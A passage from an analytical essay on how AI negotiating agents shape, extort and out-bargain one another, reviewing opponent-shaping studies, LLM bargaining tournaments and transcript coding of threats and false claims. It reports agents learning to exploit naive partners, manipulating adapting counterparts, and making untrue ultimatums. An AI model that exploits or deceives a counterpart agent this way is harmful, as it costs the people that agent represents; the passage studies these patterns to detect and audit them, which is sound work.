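*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of this kind in a more complicated game. It trained shapers in CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. The players can also "zap" each other, which temporarily freezes the victim. The naive learners did more of the cleaning than the shaper, but they earned more than naive learners whose partners had trained with other methods, because there were fewer zaps and more apples. One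 could reasonably object to the division of work, but not claim that the shaper made its partner poorer, at least compared with those other partners.

### The pattern over time

During training, the shaper's rate of cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma started high, dropped sharply, and then levelled off at a rate that kept the partner cooperating. The shaper then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. During the plateau, each cooperative move earned the shaper 1 point less in that round than defecting would have, so a player interested only in the current round would have defected.

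The shapers also cut their own cooperation sooner with more cooperative partners. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the partners by changing the letters that stood for the two moves, which gave them partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers ended with between 3.95 and 3.99 points against all three.

Other experiments had different patterns. In Chicken, the shaper sharply reduced its swerving early in training, which forced the partner into the worse role. In Matching Pennies, the shaper's wins were split evenly between heads and tails, so counting each player's moves separately would reveal nothing unusual. The shapers that Meulemans and colleagues trained for the prisoner's dilemma defected little at first and exploited their partners towards the end.

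In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a shaper and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds each, the naive learner's cooperation rose to 92.9% while the shaper's fell to 16.4%.

In all three prisoner's dilemma experiments, the partner's cooperation rises or stays high as the shaper's falls. When both players are naive learners, both stop cooperating. A fall in one player's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of shaping, and the analyst needs to plot both players' cooperation rates together.

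The experiments also differ in when the pattern appears. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' work, it developed throughout training, while the shaper was still learning to shape. In the other two studies, the shaper had already finished that training, and the gap appeared during a series of games with one partner. A seller's agent that can already shape buyers when it enters a marketplace would more closely resemble the shapers in those two studies.

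### Ruling out other explanations

A fixed strategy can also teach a naive learner to cooperate, as in Press and Dyson's simulations of extortion. To test whether their shaper's final strategy was enough to do this, Lee and colleagues reran each series with the shaper using that strategy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final strategy could exploit a partner that already cooperated but could not teach one to cooperate, so the partner's cooperation in the original series depended on how the shaper's strategy had changed over the series.

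For the desk sale, the equivalent test would pair the seller's agent, behaving as it did in the thirty-first deal, with a copy of the buyer's agent that has no notes. If prices still climb to $90, the seller is using a fixed strategy that would work on any newcomer. If they stay low, the earlier deals had prepared the buyer to accept higher prices. Either result could support a complaint, but the analyst would examine different parts of the log in each case.

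The shaper might instead have won because it had more information. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by giving one of two naive learners a tally of all the moves so far in the episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still earned 1.00. In Matching Pennies, they scored −0.05 and 0.05. The extra information alone had no visible effect in either game.

In Chicken, being better informed seemed to help a great deal. The better-informed player averaged 2.60 against the other player's 1.38 and came out ahead in four of five runs. But the two models' initial habits had decided who would win. At the very start of training, the better-informed player already went straight while the other swerved in 40% of rounds. Changing the other player's move labels reversed both this starting behaviour and the result, so that the better-informed player earned 1.00 and the other 3.00 in every run.

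The informed learner's tally reset to zero after each episode, whereas the shaper's continued through the sequence, and only the shaper's reward covered the whole sequence. The results show that a better view of the current episode isn't enough, but they don't show whether a longer memory would have some effect without the longer-term reward. A seller's records of a buyer's past behaviour are therefore weak evidence of shaping, especially as most businesses keep such records.

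### Partners that adapt without retraining

All the partners so far learned by changing their parameters. A deployed language model's parameters usually don't change between deals, but the model can still adapt to what it reads in the conversation or in its notes. The agent in the trained buyer's history adapts this way.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this kind of adaptation is enough to make an agent exploitable. They worked with small recurrent networks, which read the history of a game one step at a time, in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 1 point each and mutual defection 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. The experiment had three steps:

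1. An agent trained against thousands of randomly chosen memory-one strategies. It learned to work out during each game what kind of player it faced and to respond accordingly.
2. The researchers froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which adapted during the game by cooperating on unfair terms.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion in this way then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then through their parameter updates.

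The second step shows that freezing an agent's parameters doesn't protect it, because the extortioner exploited the agent's ability to adjust to a counterpart. But the extortioner had to train for a long time against that particular agent. A seller would need similar access to the buyer's agent, which may be easy to get if the agent runs on a model anyone can rent.

The extortioner's score depended on the training method. With the researchers' own method, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue before choosing a move, it earned about 0.9 points a round, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With a more standard method, it earned about 1.25. Games played with the standard method followed an irregular course, which Weis and colleagues took as a sign that the agent may have found a more complex way to manipulate its victim. An analyst who looked only for a regular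 pattern of extortion could miss this manipulation.

The third step also has an exception. With the standard method, pairs trained with some random seeds moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection.

In two studies, learning agents cooperated only when they trained with a mix of partners. Weis and colleagues had agents play half their games with other learners and half with random fixed strategies, and the learners came to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that received a description of their counterpart at the start, since they no longer had to work out whom they faced. Meulemans and colleagues likewise found cooperation in groups that mixed shapers with naive learners, but not in groups of shapers alone. The adaptability that lets a counterpart extort an agent thus also seems to help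 learners cooperate, so a developer who removed it to protect a buyer might also lose some good deals.

Meulemans and colleagues found that when LOLA agents calculated many of their partner's updates ahead, both earned little while each tried to extort the other. This outcome looks like ordinary mutual defection, but when the researchers paired one of these agents with a new naive learner, it extorted the learner. Equally poor results in a log therefore don't rule out that either agent was attempting exploitation, although neither succeeded against the other.

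### Looking for shaping in a deployed agent's log

The researchers knew which agents were playing, when each one updated and what every move was worth. An analyst with a marketplace log would have to reconstruct much of this. The log must link all of a counterpart's deals, even if the counterpart uses several accounts. It must also record when the buyer's agent changed, whether through a new model version, an edited prompt or a new entry in its notes.

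Sometimes a single customer's log is not enough to detect exploitation. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a learner typically updates from many games together, so a move in one game affects how it behaves in all the others after the update. Suppose a developer regularly retrains a buyer's agent on the negotiations of thousands of customers. A seller could lose money by stalling with some customers and recover it from others once the retrained agent had learned to offer more. The customers who overpaid might never have met the seller before. Only the developer, or a marketplace with everyone's records, could connect the overpayments to the earlier stalling.

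Even with complete logs, several kinds of innocent behaviour look similar:

- **Introductory offers.** A seller gives new customers a discount, keeps it for a while and then withdraws it gradually. The seller may well hope to form a habit, but customers know the practice and marketplaces generally allow it.
- **Rising costs.** A supplier that becomes less generous because its own costs have gone up may keep its customers simply because they have no better alternative.
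- **A partner that is generous by design.** If the buyer's agent always cooperates, a naive learner on the other side will gradually discover that it can stop. The same gap opens between the two agents, although the learner has made no attempt to influence its partner.

The third case also counts as using a weakness, but the remedy would be to replace the buyer's agent. The analyst can recognise this case by running the buyer's agent with an ordinary naive learner. If the buyer's agent stays just as generous, the original seller did not teach it to be generous.

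Lee and colleagues accidentally produced another case of unequal results without shaping. They trained an agent for the Coin Game, where two players collect coins and a player loses 2 points when the other takes their coin. The learning rule that emerged was practically the same as an ordinary learner's, and the researchers concluded that the agent did not shape its opponents. The agent still earned 0.230 points a step against a naive learner, which lost 0.216. One learner can outperform another for many reasons, including a better learning method.

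The buyer's side can test whether the seller's stalling changed the buyer's behaviour, even without access to the seller's agent. The trained buyer's notes contain 30 prices and the delay before each deal. The analyst can keep the prices but shuffle the delays, so that long waits no longer follow low offers, and ask the buyer to open a thirty-first negotiation. If the buyer now opens at $75 instead of $88, it had been responding to the link between low offers and delay, which would show that the seller's pattern of stalling changed its behaviour. The test can't show whether the seller stalled for that purpose, but the seller's conduct with other buyers is relevant to that question.

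### From two moves to a negotiation

These experiments show that shaping is possible, but not that it is easy or common. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model from 2024 that gave one-token answers without written reasoning. They also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and partner, which would be harder for a seller dealing with strangers. The results also depended somewhat on the prompt's format. When the prompt showed the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table, the shaper's score fell from 3.96 to 3.50 and its partner's rose from 0.10 to 0.53.

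There is little evidence yet that larger models are harder to shape. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests language models in a hiding and seeking game, where the most advanced opponent models how another agent learns. A version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as the seeker and −11.1 as the hider. The version with 72 billion did worse in both roles, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. The runs also differed in their prompts and other settings, so the comparison is rough.

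Games with two moves also leave out most of what happens in a negotiation, where prices can change by any amount, the parties often don't know each other's payoffs and, most importantly, they can talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect that language could strengthen shaping, weaken it or change its character. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) takes a step in this direction with agents that try to influence their counterpart's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method could improve results in simple, controlled games, but it was sensitive to technical settings in richer games with hidden roles. One sentence from a seller's agent about a rival bidder could change what a buyer's agent expects as much as 30 deals would.

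## Bargaining experiments: how language-model agents divide a known surplus

Bargaining experiments let agents talk and set prices freely, which games with two moves do not. The researchers also assign both reservation values, so they can compute each agent's share of the surplus. Analysts usually can't do this for other deals, because nobody outside the deal knows both values.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had agents bargain over 600 products drawn from Craigslist and Amazon data. Each agent's private prompt stated its price limit, which its counterpart never saw. Agents made binding offers with one command and sent messages with another, so prices mentioned in conversation were clearly not offers. The buyer's limit was above the seller's for 400 products and below it for the other 200, where no price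 could suit both and the right result was no deal.

With the limits known, four measures follow from the log:

- **Surplus share:** one party's fraction of the surplus, for completed deals only.
- **Agreement rate:** the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal.
- **Efficiency:** the total gain of both parties, divided by the largest total they could have achieved.
- **Rate of loss-making deals:** how often an agent accepts terms beyond its own limit, which leaves its owner worse off than no deal.

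In the desk sale, a deal at any price between the $40 and $100 limits creates the full $60 surplus. Efficiency can fall only if the talks fail or the surplus is negative. If a contract also sets a quantity, the agents can also waste part of the surplus by agreeing on an order that is too small.

The formula for shares fails when one side takes a loss on the deal. If the buyer's agent paid $110 for the desk, the seller's share would be 70 ÷ 60, or 117%, and the buyer's would be −17%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes such a case from the consumer experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game*. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, and the buyer's agent paid $900 for it.

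### What happens when failed negotiations drop out

Researchers can compute a surplus share only for negotiations that end in a deal, which can badly distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents, each acting for a seller, negotiate over ten identical desks apiece. One is flexible and sells all ten at $76 each. The other holds firm and sells four at $94 each, while the other six buyers walk away.

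| | Flexible agent | Firm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's share in completed deals | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 40% |
| Seller's share of all available surplus | 60% | 36% |
| Buyers' share of all available surplus | 40% | 4% |
| Surplus lost | 0% | 60% |

The firm agent earned its owner $216, compared with $360 for the flexible agent, but it looks like much the better bargainer if we count only completed deals. An analyst who had only the four completed logs might also conclude that buyers in this market are easy to exploit, because those logs leave out the six buyers who resisted.

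Agents played more than 180,000 negotiations in an international competition. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes its round-robin format, modelled on Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. One entrant instructed an agent to win by ruthless tactics regardless of fairness. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value for itself.

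Dropping loss-making deals causes a different distortion. The main block of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply-chain bargaining, contains 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model. The analysis of what determines the split uses 1,998 of them, leaving out 24 that failed and 138 that left one party with an expected loss. Excluding the 138 is reasonable, since a share of 117% means little, but in 109 of them the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and those deals are the ones to check first for exploited buyers.

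A simple way to account for failed negotiations is to multiply an agent's average share of the surplus by its agreement rate, as Bergemann and colleagues do. The firm agent averages 90% of the surplus when it reaches a deal but reaches one in only 40% of negotiations, so its adjusted share is 36%. Loss-making deals are better reported separately, with the size of the loss.

### Unequal splits between identical agents

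The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran had five models play every model, including themselves, in both roles. That made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), a notice of what is probably the same research, presents it as an answer to which AI system comes out ahead. Two models did come out ahead in both roles, but the role itself mattered a great deal:

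| Model | Buyer's share in deals | With failures as zero | Seller's share in deals | With failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

In this marketplace, correcting for failed negotiations changes the numbers more than the ranking. Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average, probably in part because they posted the opening price. Even o3, the strongest buyer, got less than half. A seller's share of 60% would therefore be slightly below average here, although above an equal split.

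Self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself, shows how unequal a split can be without any difference in ability. When o3 sold to o3, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 88.4%. With the desk's limits, these shares correspond to prices of about $81 and $93. The $93 price is $23 above the $70 midpoint, but nearly $11 of that excess also appears when both agents are the same, so the stronger model's treatment of the weaker one may not explain all of it.

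The other $12 reflects the difference between the two buyers, which, based on the log, seems to come from how much each conceded per round. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining room to raise its offer in each round, against 47% for o3. A desk buyer that had offered $50 and could still go up by $50 would next offer about $83 at Flash's rate and $73 at o3's. Despite its larger concessions, Flash completed the fewest deals as a buyer, and it also ended its negotiations soonest.

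The tournament's top seller opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded quickly enough to close. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which the seller learns how much each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. That would come close to using a weakness in the buyer's agent. However, different prices alone don't establish price discrimination. A seller that opened at $120 and cut its price by $5 after every refusal, for every buyer, would sell for $95 to a hasty buyer and $75 to a patient one. To show that the seller adapted, an analyst would have to find that it conceded differently after the same offers.

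The 200 products with no possible bargain provide stronger evidence of harm. As the buyer, o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. No other buyer caused such losses in more than 0.4% of cases on average, and o3 never did so against itself. These sellers would have been better off walking away, so the result doesn't depend on what a fair split is. The buyer's share of the fault is still unclear, because the sellers broke an explicit instruction and the standard prompt encouraged every agent to use pressure.

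### Bargaining styles that differ by provider

In the supply-chain experiments, a seller could produce goods for $30 each and a buyer could resell them for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They negotiated a quantity and a total payment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 9,840 negotiations across all its experiments.

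In the main block, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Efficiency falls to 66.2% if deals lose value with each round of delay at the rates announced to the agents. Both efficiency figures measure the total surplus, so they don't show whether one side took most of it.

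When copies of the same model bargained, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, the buyer took 91.4%. An analyst who saw one of those logs without the models' names could reasonably suspect that the buyer was a much stronger model than the seller, though both were the same model.

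Matches between models from different providers suggest a simpler explanation, that Qwen3-Max is a weak seller. When it sold to the other two companies' flagships, it kept only 27.3% of the surplus. When it bought from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, it got 61.2%, far below the 91.4% it got when buying from itself. Much of its apparent strength as a buyer therefore came from its own weakness as a seller. All three models were flagships, so a comparison based only on capability tier would have missed this.

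The study also pairs a stronger and a weaker model from the same provider. These are the buyer's shares:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

When GPT-5-mini buys from GPT-5.2, it gets nearly 15 percentage points less than half of the surplus. The share of this shortfall attributed to the capability gap depends on which agent the analyst replaces. Giving the buyer the stronger model would raise its share by only 2.7 points. Giving the seller the weaker model would raise the buyer's share by 6.7 points. Either change would leave most of the shortfall in place. The buyer's owner would care about the first comparison, because the owner can change only the buyer's model.

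The factors in the main design, which do not include the provider, together explain only 15% of the variation in the split. The patience that researchers assigned to the agents accounts for 90% of that explained variation, but it had less effect than theory predicts. Impatient buyers got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with 13% in the theoretical solution, and patient buyers got 70.9%, compared with 91%. In both cases the split was closer to equal than predicted, so a buyer with 40% may have received far more than its bargaining position justified.

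Conversation also affected the split. When the researchers removed messages and allowed only formal offers, the buyer's share in bargaining between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. For other models, the split shifted towards the seller.

### Where stronger models start to take more

Testing whether capability itself leads to unfair splits requires many models of varying strength. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. They measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of model answers, and by how many tokens a model could use for reasoning. Agents allocated items in one game, bargained over a treaty in another, and decided how to fund shared projects in the third. The researchers also varied how strongly the agents' interests conflicted and the number of agents,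 up to ten.

A Princeton senior thesis of the same name, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines an unfair share using an "exploitation index" that compares each agent's result with a fair baseline. For items and treaties, the baseline is the Nash solution. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, where each participant pays in proportion to their benefit. If a $90 project is worth $80 to one participant and $40 to another, they would pay $60 and $30.

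Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents increased the joint surplus and extracted more from weaker counterparts. The crossover from fair to exploitative play already lies within the range of current frontier models.

"Exploitative" here describes the result of a deal, and it can include deals that helped the weaker side. Suppose two equal agents create 100 points and get 50 each. One owner then switches to a stronger agent, and the total rises to 120. If the stronger agent takes 55%, its counterpart gets 54 points, 4 more than before. If it takes 65%, the counterpart gets 42, 8 fewer than before. Both results are unfair by the standard of an equal split, but only the second fits the researchers' warning that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

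*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was high, more capable models did not always do better, and that extra reasoning did not reliably improve a model's bargaining. Similarly, in the supply-chain study, more reasoning by GPT-5.2 shortened the talks but did not significantly change the split.

The treaty game is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report that it was more stable than the other two when agents differed in capability, while the thesis lists diplomatic accords among the games where signs of exploitation were strongest. It would be unwise to assume that a capability gap that seemed safe in one game is safe in another, let alone in a market. In addition, LMArena Elo measures which answers people like, so an agent with a high score can still sell too cheaply.

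### Opening prices and round numbers

Some differences in how much of the surplus agents get come from habits that have little to do with the counterpart. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models in three games. In the simplest, a seller with a minimum of 40 bargained with a buyer who would pay up to 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both, although it scores similarly to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

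The researchers then had each model play against itself and widened the gap between the two limits from 10 to 90. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the seller earned more than the buyer until the gap reached about 50, after which the buyer earned more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. The size of the surplus could therefore change which of the same two agents appeared to exploit the other.

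Round numbers may be part of the reason. Sellers with minimums from 20 to 40 often opened at 50 regardless of their minimum. If the buyer's limit is 70 and the price ends at 50, a seller with a minimum of 20 gets 60% of the surplus and a seller with a minimum of 40 gets 33%, even though the logs of the two negotiations could be identical.

Final prices also closely tracked opening prices. Both were measured as positions between the two limits, and their rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean they always rose together. Ríos and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number mentioned. But the calculation may exaggerate the effect, because it adjusts both prices by the same limits. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, the adjusted prices would still rise and fall together as the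 limits changed. A cleaner test would keep the limits fixed and have the researchers choose the opening price.

Anchoring would also let a seller take a large share without knowing anything about the buyer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives some reason to think this is common. In negotiations over several attributes, agents often worked out early and accurately what their counterpart wanted, but didn't reliably use this knowledge when trading concessions. Opening anchors and small accommodations influenced the results more. An analyst who finds a correct guess about the buyer in the seller's private reasoning should therefore check whether it changed the seller's next offer.

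### What agents do with the other side's limits

An agent could also take a larger share because it has more information. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, kept the models, instructions and markets fixed and changed only what the agents learned about each other. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item. With "least" information, each knew only its own limit. With "coarse" information, each also learned whether any price would benefit both. With "full" information, each learned the other's exact limit.

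They scored each negotiation with a version of the Nash product:

score = 4 × (buyer's limit − price) × (price − seller's limit) ÷ (surplus)²

An equal split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. The $90 desk sale would score 4 × 10 × 50 ÷ 3,600 = 0.56. A sale at $50 would score the same, so the measure shows how lopsided a deal is but not which side gained more.

Each of the ten models played against a copy of itself. In negotiations of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when information went from coarse to full, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. If every Grok negotiation had ended in a deal with the same split, a score of 0.17 would mean that one side took about 96% of the surplus. The score would also be 0.17 if all deals were equal and 83% of negotiations failed, but Erdogan and colleagues report that the agreements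 themselves became less balanced.

Both copies of Grok 4.7 had the same ability and information, so differences in these can't explain the imbalance, but the order of moves may. The agent sending the last message could only accept or reject, so the other agent's final proposal was a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agent making such an offer can keep almost all of the surplus if it knows the other's exact limit.

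A second game, in which agents traded several resources, allowed the researchers to measure conduct as well as results. They call a counteroffer "extractive" if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the counterpart's gain and the total, compared with the previous offer. Suppose agent A values X at 2 and Y at 5, while agent B values X at 5 and Y at 2:

| Proposed trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
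|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A gives 1 X for 2 Y | 8 | 1 | 9 |

If A replies to the first proposal with the second, A gains 2 and B loses 5. Full information led several models to make more of these counteroffers. It reduced the total gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but raised it from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, which apparently could not find good trades as well without the exact values.

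Counting extractive counteroffers is useful because bargainers can behave very differently and still achieve similar total gains. In the chip-trading games that Qian and colleagues studied, people and language models achieved similar total gains, although people made fairer-looking proposals and faced more refusals. However, the count requires both sides' valuations, and it doesn't work for negotiations over a single price, where a counteroffer moves money from one side to the other without changing the total. Most marketplaces would also permit extractive counteroffers, so they are primarily a sign of hard bargaining.

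Full information reduced the total gain most in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gain fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% because agents demanded too much to trade. If the desk's buyer and seller knew each other's limits, the buyer might bid $45 and the seller ask $95, and they would lose the $60 surplus. A marketplace that collects reservation values for later audits therefore has a reason to keep them from the agents. Erdogan and colleagues mention the option of giving exact values to a mediator, who can construct a deal without revealing them.

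### Does it matter how the stronger agent did it?

The same lopsided share can therefore come from skill, a cautious counterpart, the seller's role, a provider's style, a round opening price or knowledge of the other side's limit. One response is that the cause hardly matters to the people who lose money. Ríos and colleagues rely on payoffs alone when they say that some models "systematically exploit weaker counterparts". Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the consumer study, similarly warns in the Stanford HAI article that people could lose money if their agent is less capable than the other side's.

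In that study, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with an equally capable agent. For a $70 desk, that is $1.40, or about 2% of the $60 surplus. If the seller's minimum had been $68 and the buyer's maximum $72, the same $1.40 would have been 35% of the surplus. Even paying 2% more could add up for someone whose agent does all their shopping, and people who can't afford the best agents would overpay most often.

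Checking each log for misconduct also arguably misses the company's decision about which model to deploy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* advises firms to choose a provider whose bargaining profile suits their objectives. A company could test many models against the cheap agents its customers use and deploy whichever takes the most from them. That agent might treat everyone alike and say nothing false, but the company would have deliberately exploited a weakness in its customers' agents. The evidence would be in the company's procurement records and test results.

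I find this persuasive as a reason to monitor markets, but less so as a way to judge a particular deal.

A steady transfer from people with weak agents to people with strong ones may be reason enough for a regulator to act, for instance by having marketplaces offer every buyer a competent default agent. But the transfer does not show that the seller in any particular deal did something wrong. A better default agent would help the inept desk buyer, but it would not stop a seller from inventing rival bidders.

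### Controls that separate the explanations

To find out why the desk sold for $90, the buyer's analyst could rerun the sale several times, changing one thing each time. The reruns would use the buyer's agent and either the seller's agent or a stand-in built on the same model.

Swapping the roles shows whether the advantage comes from the agent or from its role. The original buyer's agent would now sell the desk and the original seller's agent would buy it, with the same limits of $40 for the seller and $100 for the buyer. If the price drops to about $50, the original seller's agent gains $50 in either role, so the advantage comes from the agent. If the price stays near $90, the advantage comes from being the seller.

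Self-play gives a baseline for each model's bargaining style. If two copies of the seller's agent also settle near $90, the original price is weak evidence of how that agent treats weaker counterparts. The analyst should run both models this way, since the results for Qwen3-Max show that an agent can get a large share in self-play because its counterpart concedes easily.

Matching capability means replacing the buyer's agent with others about as strong as the seller's. These should come from several providers, because models in the same tier can bargain very differently. People could be another comparison group. *PieArena* (2026) has models negotiate business-school cases with known payoffs, and its data include 167 sessions between people at a business school. If strong agents and experienced people also pay close to $90, the buyer's agent probably wasn't the problem.

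The experiments are less informative about outside options. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* sets the value of walking away to zero for both sides, which isolates the bargaining but removes the kind of dependence that the patient seller profited from. In the desk example, the analyst could add a second shop selling an identical desk for $75. If the buyer's agent still pays $90, it is ignoring a better alternative and needs fixing. If it now pays $75 or less, the original price probably reflected the buyer's lack of alternatives.

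The analyst could then keep the second shop and vary only what the buyer's agent says about it. If the seller's agent asks $75 when it hears about the other shop and $90 when the buyer claims to have no other option, it is setting its price by the buyer's apparent need. If it makes the same offers in both cases, it is not pricing by need, even if some buyers end up paying $90.

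## Transcript studies: threats, false claims and pressure

An analyst needs the seller's agent, or a good stand-in for it, to rerun the desk sale with a different sentence about the second shop. Without either, the analyst can still read the agents' messages to each other. Researchers have begun to do this for thousands of negotiations at a time, sorting the messages by tactic and checking which tactics are associated with good deals.

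### How researchers code a transcript

Coding usually takes four steps:

1. The researchers write a list of tactics, with a definition and sample lines for each.
2. Annotators, who may be people or language models, mark where each tactic occurs.
3. A second annotator labels some of the same transcripts independently, and the researchers measure how well the two agree.
4. The researchers compare the results of agents that used a tactic with the results of agents that didn't.

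The third step needs care when a tactic is rare, because annotators will then agree on most messages by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark 10 of 100 messages as threats, but only 5 of these are the same messages. They agree on 90% of the messages, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did, but they disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them marked. Two annotators who each picked 10 messages at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is a fairer score here because it counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance: (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44.

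Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, coded the talks between agents playing a board game. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board, and entering a square uses up one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and two green, and Blue with 14 blue and two green. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip left over, but scores nothing without reaching it. On "mutually dependent" boards, each player needs two of the other's chips to finish. On "asymmetric" boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

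The agents have eight turns to negotiate a contract before either moves. In one version, each can promise the other up to 20 points, to be transferred on reaching the goal. Six models played against copies of themselves and were instructed to be selfish.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then checked the talks for ten tactics: checking the route together, costing it square by square, appealing to fairness, arguing that the other side needs the deal more, opening with an extreme demand, conceding in small steps, issuing an ultimatum, refusing to engage, using guilt, and using deadline pressure. Models differed in the tactics they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of contracts, compared with 39% for the other models.

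Wyse and colleagues report no check of these labels against human coders, and one of their examples suggests that such a check would have been useful. They illustrate deadline pressure with a line from Haiku: "If you don't accept this, I proceed independently and you score 0 points." The published excerpt contains no deadline and fits their definition of an ultimatum at least as well. Haiku's statement was also untrue, because either player could finish alone on the board being played.

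### Four statements that look alike

Labels such as "pressure" or "threat" are too broad for judging a deal. At least four different statements could have pushed the desk buyer towards $90:

| Statement | Sample line | Fact outside the transcript that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an outside offer | "Someone else has offered me $88." | Whether the seller's other conversations contain that offer, and whether it was still open |
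| Warning | "If you order after Thursday, the courier can't deliver by Friday." | The courier's timetable |
| Ultimatum | "$90 is my final price. Otherwise I'll keep the desk." | Whether the seller was free to sell elsewhere or not at all, and whether its instructions allowed less |
| Threat | "Pay $90 or I'll report your account." | Whether the seller would file the complaint if it had no sale to gain by it |

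The first line is either true or false. In a warning, the speaker predicts a loss that it doesn't control. In an ultimatum, the speaker predicts only that there will be no deal. In a threat, the speaker proposes to impose a loss that it would not otherwise impose, which is close to Nozick's definition. When a speaker predicts something bad, the analyst can ask whether the harm goes beyond losing the deal, then whether the speaker controls it, and then whether the speaker would have caused it anyway.

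The last question is often the hard one. "If you back out now, I'll leave a bad review" is a notice of normal practice if the seller's agent reviews every buyer who withdraws, but a threat if it reviews only those who refuse its price. The seller's past reviews, which are public in many marketplaces, would show which it is.

"Accounts with open disputes sometimes get suspended, so I'd hate for this to drag on" is worded as a warning, but it works as a threat because the seller decides whether to open a dispute. A warning can be false without being a threat. If the seller says the courier doesn't deliver next-day orders on Fridays when it does, the seller has deceived the buyer about the timetable. An ultimatum the seller would have dropped after one more refusal is a bluff, which most people accept as part of haggling.

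In the board game, a player negotiating a contract can do little to harm another player beyond refusing to help, so the study provides a lot of evidence about ultimatums but almost none about threats in this narrower sense.

### Ultimatums with and without leverage

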